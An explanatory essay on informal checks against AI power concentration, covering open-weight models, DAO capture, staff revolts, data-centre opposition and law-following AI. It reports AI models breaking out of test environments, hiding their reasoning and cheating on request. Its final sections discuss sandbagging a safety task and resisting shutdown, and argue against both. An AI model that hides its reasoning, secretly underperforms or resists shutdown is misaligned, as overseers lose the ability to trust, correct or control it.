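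Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some areas waited almost a year for power. The solar panels and batteries at Casa Pueblo, a community organisation in the town of Adjuntas, kept working. Neighbours came to charge phones and run breathing machines. The town has since built a shared solar grid for local businesses.

These cases involve storms, so they are weaker evidence of how the tools would perform against a hostile ruler or supplier, who would try to defeat the people using them. In November 2024, the Chinese company Deye remotely disabled solar equipment it had made for some American owners, apparently because of a dispute with a distributor, although the panels on their roofs were undamaged. A community that wants solar power as protection against its suppliers has to choose equipment that runs without an internet connection and learn to repair it.

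### AI on one's own machines

Open-weight models offer the same kind of fallback for AI. Once people download a model, its developer cannot read their questions or quietly change its answers. The model's value as a fallback depends partly on how far it trails the best closed models. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months (*Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*). At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models were still some months behind, and most were Chinese.

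Few people can run those models at home. A model with a trillion parameters, stored compactly at half a byte each, needs 500 gigabytes of memory, while the best graphics card for home computers in 2025 had 32. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes and fits. In August 2025, Epoch AI calculated that models small enough for one such card matched the best closed models of six to twelve months earlier. That lag is much shorter than the five years Buterin would expect between a supercomputer and a laptop.

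The comparison leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI used such models to find the cryptographic weaknesses, so the gap between public models understates the companies' lead. A few months can also matter a great deal for some tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the British institute's hardest network, but its successor did every time. A community using a model one generation behind might therefore write letters and check a politician's figures almost as well as anyone, yet have no defence against an attack by the newest model.

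The hardware comes from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run advanced AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Governments already use these bottlenecks to control which countries can buy the best chips. Owners keep the chips they have, but if one in ten failed each year and they could not replace them, they would have 59 per cent left after five years. Open-weight users also depend on a few companies continuing to release their models for free, because they cannot train competitive new ones themselves. A company that had pulled far ahead would have less reason to do so, and Chinese developers could stop for commercial or political reasons.

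### Whether decentralised groups stay that way

Community-owned tools still need someone to run them. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) try to do this without a boss. Members hold digital tokens that carry votes, and programs on a blockchain, a public record that no single user controls, carry out the decisions. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on how DAOs work in practice.

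In a study of 342 DAOs, voters who each held more than 5 per cent of the votes on a proposal together controlled 76.2 per cent of the voting power. Average turnout was about 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in ordinary companies. At that turnout, someone with slightly over 3.15 per cent of all tokens can outvote everyone else who votes. Another study examined 872 DAOs and found that in about 7.5 per cent of them, founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes, on average, to decide alone. Insiders therefore did not have complete control of most DAOs, though a few large holders could still dominate.

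The problem is worse because voting tokens are for sale. In 2024, a wealthy trader known as Humpy gathered enough tokens in Compound, a lending service, to pass a proposal to move some of its funds to a vault his group controlled. Anyone could see this in the public records, but many members had not voted.

DAOs do better at short, simple tasks. ConstitutionDAO raised over $40 million from thousands of people within days to bid for an original copy of the United States Constitution. It lost the auction, offered refunds and dissolved before anyone could entrench themselves.

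The drift also happens where nobody can buy influence, as on wikis, which are websites that volunteers write together. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, studied 683 wikis and found that as they grew, early leaders tended to keep the administrators' positions and use them against other experienced contributors. Influence over Community Notes has likewise shifted towards its busiest raters and AI writers. Freeman's discussion groups had the same problem without any technology, and her remedies, such as rotating jobs, would suit online groups too.

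Members of an online group have the advantage that they can leave and take nearly everything with them. In 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a social network that runs on a blockchain. Several cryptocurrency exchanges then used their customers' tokens to help him vote out the people who ran the network. Many users responded by copying the software and its records to a new network, Hive, leaving out the company's tokens. They could do this because copying Steem cost very little, whereas people who fall out with the owner of a power station or a chip factory cannot copy it.

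## Refusal by staff, the public and AI systems

A researcher's leverage over an AI company comes from being hard to replace and from knowing what the company is doing. If she leaves, she cannot take the models or data centres with her, unlike Steem's users, who could copy the network and leave when it changed hands. People who live near a planned data centre also have leverage, because the company needs local land, water and electricity. AI systems could refuse orders too, if their developers train them to.

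### Two staff revolts that succeeded

In early 2018, Google employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war, and around a dozen resigned. The signers were only about 5 per cent of the workforce, but Google was competing hard for AI researchers and would lose only a tiny fraction of its revenue by dropping Maven. Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and let the contract run out in 2019.

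The Pentagon lost little, because other contractors carried on with Maven. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it withdrew its earlier concession by removing the promise about weapons from its principles.

OpenAI's staff had far more leverage in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered them jobs, and they could see from the growing list of signatures that their colleagues would go too. Their departure would have left the board with an almost empty company. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left.

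That revolt overturned a formal check. OpenAI's rules let a non-profit board dismiss the chief executive, and the board had done so. The employees also had money at stake, because the company was preparing a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion. People still disagree about whether the board was right, but the episode shows that staff can use their leverage to protect a leader as well as to restrain one.

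### Letters, leaks and resignations since 2024

Staff can warn the public only if they are free to speak. In May 2024, leaked documents showed that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the threat within days because it had no good public defence and gave up little by doing so.

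In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court to hear their objections to a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. They could no longer refuse to work for the company, but they knew what it had promised its recruits. The next month, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The company had been negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked the plan, so the former employees probably did more to support this formal check than to force the change themselves.

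A dispute in February 2026 followed the same pattern as Maven. The Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own companies to refuse the same demands. Anthropic refused. The department then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). After an outcry, OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance. The protest therefore affected the terms, but the department still obtained AI, because a supplier's refusal has little effect when a rival is ready to replace it.

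Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that several researchers resigned that month, some in protest. In the same week, OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone (Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). Hirschman's warning about exit applies here, because when a company's most worried employees leave, it loses the people most likely to object from the inside.

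Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who speak moderately in public express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science research, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon also asked other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

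eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports the researcher's fear that competition could push even a careful company into accepting greater risks, though he did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners at the time. Another researcher, Marks, gave a similar account in Fortune (2026), saying that the most senior employees worry most, but companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. This is close to the prisoner's dilemma, since each company would prefer that everyone slow down but is unwilling to do so alone. One resignation cannot change those incentives, but the public did learn from it what some insiders privately believe. Kuran thought people often lack this kind of knowledge about one another.

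By November, such doubts had spread well beyond the few people willing to be named. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

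OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply shows that staff pressure caused these changes. The sources made no joint demand, and the views of "more than two dozen" people don't show how many of their thousands of colleagues agree. Employees who read the article could learn that others shared their doubts, but not whether enough of them would join in refusing to work. They would have learned more from an anonymous staff poll.

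### When AI does the researchers' work

The OpenAI revolt of 2023 worked because the company could not run without its staff. If people do all of a laboratory's work and half of them walk out, output falls by half. If AI does 90 per cent of the work and can carry on without them, the same walkout reduces output by 5 per cent. Output would fall much further if AI could not do the remaining tasks, because a few people could then hold up everything else.

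AI companies have a strong reason to automate those tasks too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, and that automating their work would help the leading company pull further ahead. In 2024, Google was already using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code. By February 2026, OpenAI's latest model had helped to train itself, according to Axios. The loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues predict for workers in general may therefore reach the people who build AI earlier than many others.

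Automation also leaves fewer witnesses. Suppose each person who knows about an abuse has a 1 in 200 chance of disclosing it, independently of the others. If 1,000 people work on a project and all of them know, the chance that at least one discloses it is 99 per cent. If AI lets 50 people run the same project, the chance falls to 22 per cent. A company could also choose those 50 for their loyalty, which would lower the chance further.

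### Models that only their makers use

Outsiders depend even more on insiders when only the company that developed a model can use it, which Stix and colleagues call internal deployment. They expect companies to have growing reasons to do this. A company may gain more from using a model to speed up its own AI research than from selling it, and selling it would help competitors. They warn that a company could gain a great deal of power this way before anyone outside noticed.

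In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff were using heavily for coding and other work. The company said it had no plans to release the model and that training such exploratory models was normal, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model built for long tasks that had behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then let some staff use it again.

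Both companies deserve credit for these disclosures, and OpenAI's shows that quick feedback can work inside a laboratory. But the companies decided what the public learned and when. The same was true that summer when, as Fortune reported, both companies announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and then paused some evaluations.

When a company uses a model only internally, several informal checks are lost. Customers cannot boycott a model the company does not sell, and journalists and outside researchers cannot test it. Only staff then know enough to object, and automation reduces their leverage.

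Staff who worry about safety may unintentionally worsen the concentration of power. According to Mills, people at both companies were debating a proposal to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only internally. That would keep the models away from criminals, but it would also give the company sole use of them. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Employees who fear power concentration as well as accidents would need to ask for limits on what the company does with the model.

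Stix and colleagues recommend that companies decide who may use an internal model and for what, set up a board to oversee its use, and share information about its abilities and test results with selected staff and government agencies. They also reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover internal use, so some existing or proposed laws might already apply. Restricting access to people who need it protects the model from thieves but reduces the number of possible whistleblowers. Giving an outside body the right to question staff in private would make up for some of that loss.

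### Neighbours of data centres

Residents can obstruct an AI company without working for it or buying anything from it. In the United States, opposition to data centres grew quickly during 2026. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, reported in *Q1 2026* that the projects disrupted in those three months were worth as much as those disrupted in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports a third-quarter count by Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct.

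| Quarter of 2026 | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae's count in the last row leaves out projects that were merely delayed, so it does not show that opposition was fading. That count had more than doubled from seven in the same quarter of 2025. The figures for blocked and delayed projects may overstate the effect of opposition, because they count a cancelled campus the same as one that may open a few months late. Even so, the disrupted projects in the second quarter amounted to more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period.

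McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that local authorities formally rejected seven of the 16 projects in Relae's count and stopped four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. Public pressure therefore worked without an official decision in at most five of the 16 cases, and some of those developers may have left because they expected a refusal.

The opposition thus exercised most of its power through permits and votes. In November 2026, voters in ten states chose to restrict data centres in 40 of 41 local measures (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports votes in 13 states and describes ten Ohio cities and villages that changed their charters to keep out the largest data centres, several with more than 70 per cent in favour.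 Groups friendly to the industry spent millions of dollars on the elections and achieved little.

The informal part came earlier, when neighbours found one another and learned from other towns' campaigns. Data Center Watch identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states by the second quarter, and a petition against one project in Tennessee gathered more than 500,000 signatures. Such groups give councillors a reason to reject projects. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that governments have also begun to act before anyone proposes a project. New York has a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centres.

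The campaigns are strong evidence that the public can still make AI companies face consequences, but few of the campaigns were about power concentration. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters worried about electricity bills, land use and local control. A developer that addresses those concerns, for instance by paying for its own power supply, could win a permit without becoming any more accountable.

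A company that is refused permission to build a data center can also try another town, state or country. If enough places refuse, the shortage of data centers could help the companies that already own the most computing power, because smaller rivals would struggle to catch up. Slower construction would still give courts, legislatures and competitors more time to respond. Which effect is larger depends on whether opposition affects the leaders and their rivals equally, and the counts by project do not show whether it does.

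### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, had no formal power over Anthropic but criticised it publicly. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, it organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories declared that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power while racing to build it first, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that served its own interests.

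Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They included safety researchers, people who want AI built as fast as possible, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Agreement across camps is more informative than agreement within one, which is why Community Notes looks for it. One charge was that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous.

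The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, but the share sale went ahead. It was the largest such sale on record, raising over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86*, the center's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Nobody knows what it would have raised without the criticism. The signatories asked people to "reject" the company's pursuit of power but did not commit to withholding anything themselves, and investors who expected a profit had little reason to stay away.

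Critics of all AI companies also face a problem when they single one out. According to eWeek, the Future of Life Institute, which grades companies on safety, gave Anthropic a C+ in the summer of 2026, the highest overall mark of those it assessed, but gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for their plans to prevent an existential disaster. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the statement. His signature is consistent with the grades, since the best of a weak group can still be unsafe. But a customer who left Anthropic because of the statement might move to a company with a worse grade.

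### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, they could in principle refuse some orders in their place. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should build AI agents that refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. They fear "AI henchmen", systems loyal enough to their users to break the law for them. They think refusal matters most in government, because a leader who breaks the law may be hard to prosecute afterwards.

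Their proposal would solve the coordination problem of the 100 officials. If a president orders 100 copies of a law-following system to delete voters from the electoral roll, no copy's refusal depends on whether 40 others will refuse. The copies will probably all refuse or all comply, because they run on the same model. But the president then has only one safeguard to defeat, and current models cannot be relied on to provide it, since those that Köbis and colleagues tested cheated on request more readily than people did.

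Law is an incomplete guide to what officials should refuse to do. A ruler who controls the legislature can make an oppressive order legal, and an AI system that only follows the law would carry it out. Some human soldiers and clerks would still refuse on grounds of conscience. Letting AI systems refuse on moral grounds too would cover such cases, but the systems or their developers would then decide which laws people must live under.

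Microsoft has the opposite worry, that AI might escape human control. In November 2025, Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that the company would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that works within limits and stays under human control. A system built this way would have to accept being shut down, even by someone whose order it had just refused.

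The two approaches are compatible when a system can refuse to delete the voters, explain why, and then let an authorised person switch it off. They would conflict if obeying the law meant resisting the shutdown. Microsoft seems right to put shutdown first in that case, because a system that resists whenever it thinks its operator is breaking the law could be mistaken, or could use the law as an excuse to take power itself.

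A danger remains when the authorised person is the one seizing power. If a system refuses his orders, he may be able to retrain it, or he can switch it off and install one that obeys. Officials are harder to replace. A ruler who dismisses 40 of them has to find and train 40 others, and the dismissed officials, unlike a system that is switched off, can still talk to journalists, testify in court or join a protest. Anyone with enough skill can also weaken the safeguards of an open-weight model.

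How much protection AI refusal gives therefore depends on who can change the model. If the president's own staff can change it in an afternoon, refusal gives very little protection. If a change needs the consent of the developer, a court and a legislative committee, he has to win over several independent groups. O'Keefe's proposal could then preserve part of the old check, but it would still depend on the engineers who must agree to remove the refusal and the officials who must approve the removal.

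### Open and hidden refusal

People also need to see a refusal to judge it. Suppose researchers ask an AI system to help test a new safety measure, and the system's training leads it to treat the task as unethical. It could decline and explain why, or appear to cooperate and do the work badly.

If an AI system openly refused a task, the researchers could answer its objection, change the task or give it to someone else. If it secretly underperformed instead, they might mistake its poor results for its best work and abandon a safety measure that works. They also could not judge whether it had good reasons for holding back, because they would not know it was doing so.

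People who spoke to Mills said that the most advanced internal models at the two companies had sometimes hidden or misrepresented their reasoning. A system that can do this could also hide that it was refusing a task.

Hidden resistance has a better reputation when humans do it. James Scott studied how poor Malaysian villagers dragged their feet and pretended not to understand, because they would have lost their livelihoods if they had resisted openly. An official under a dictator may misplace files on purpose for the same reason. Many people would also be glad if the dictator's AI secretly did its work badly.

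An AI system that secretly does poor work for a dictator might do the same to other users. A villager who works slowly delays one landlord's harvest, but a single model may do millions of tasks for a hospital, a court and an opposition party as well as for the dictator. If it secretly underperforms whenever it disapproves, none of them can trust its work. Developers can remove much of the need for secrecy by letting the system refuse openly without penalty and by recording its reasons. If a government uses the system, a court or an auditor would need direct access to that record, because an official who gave an unlawful order would have a strong reason to delete it.
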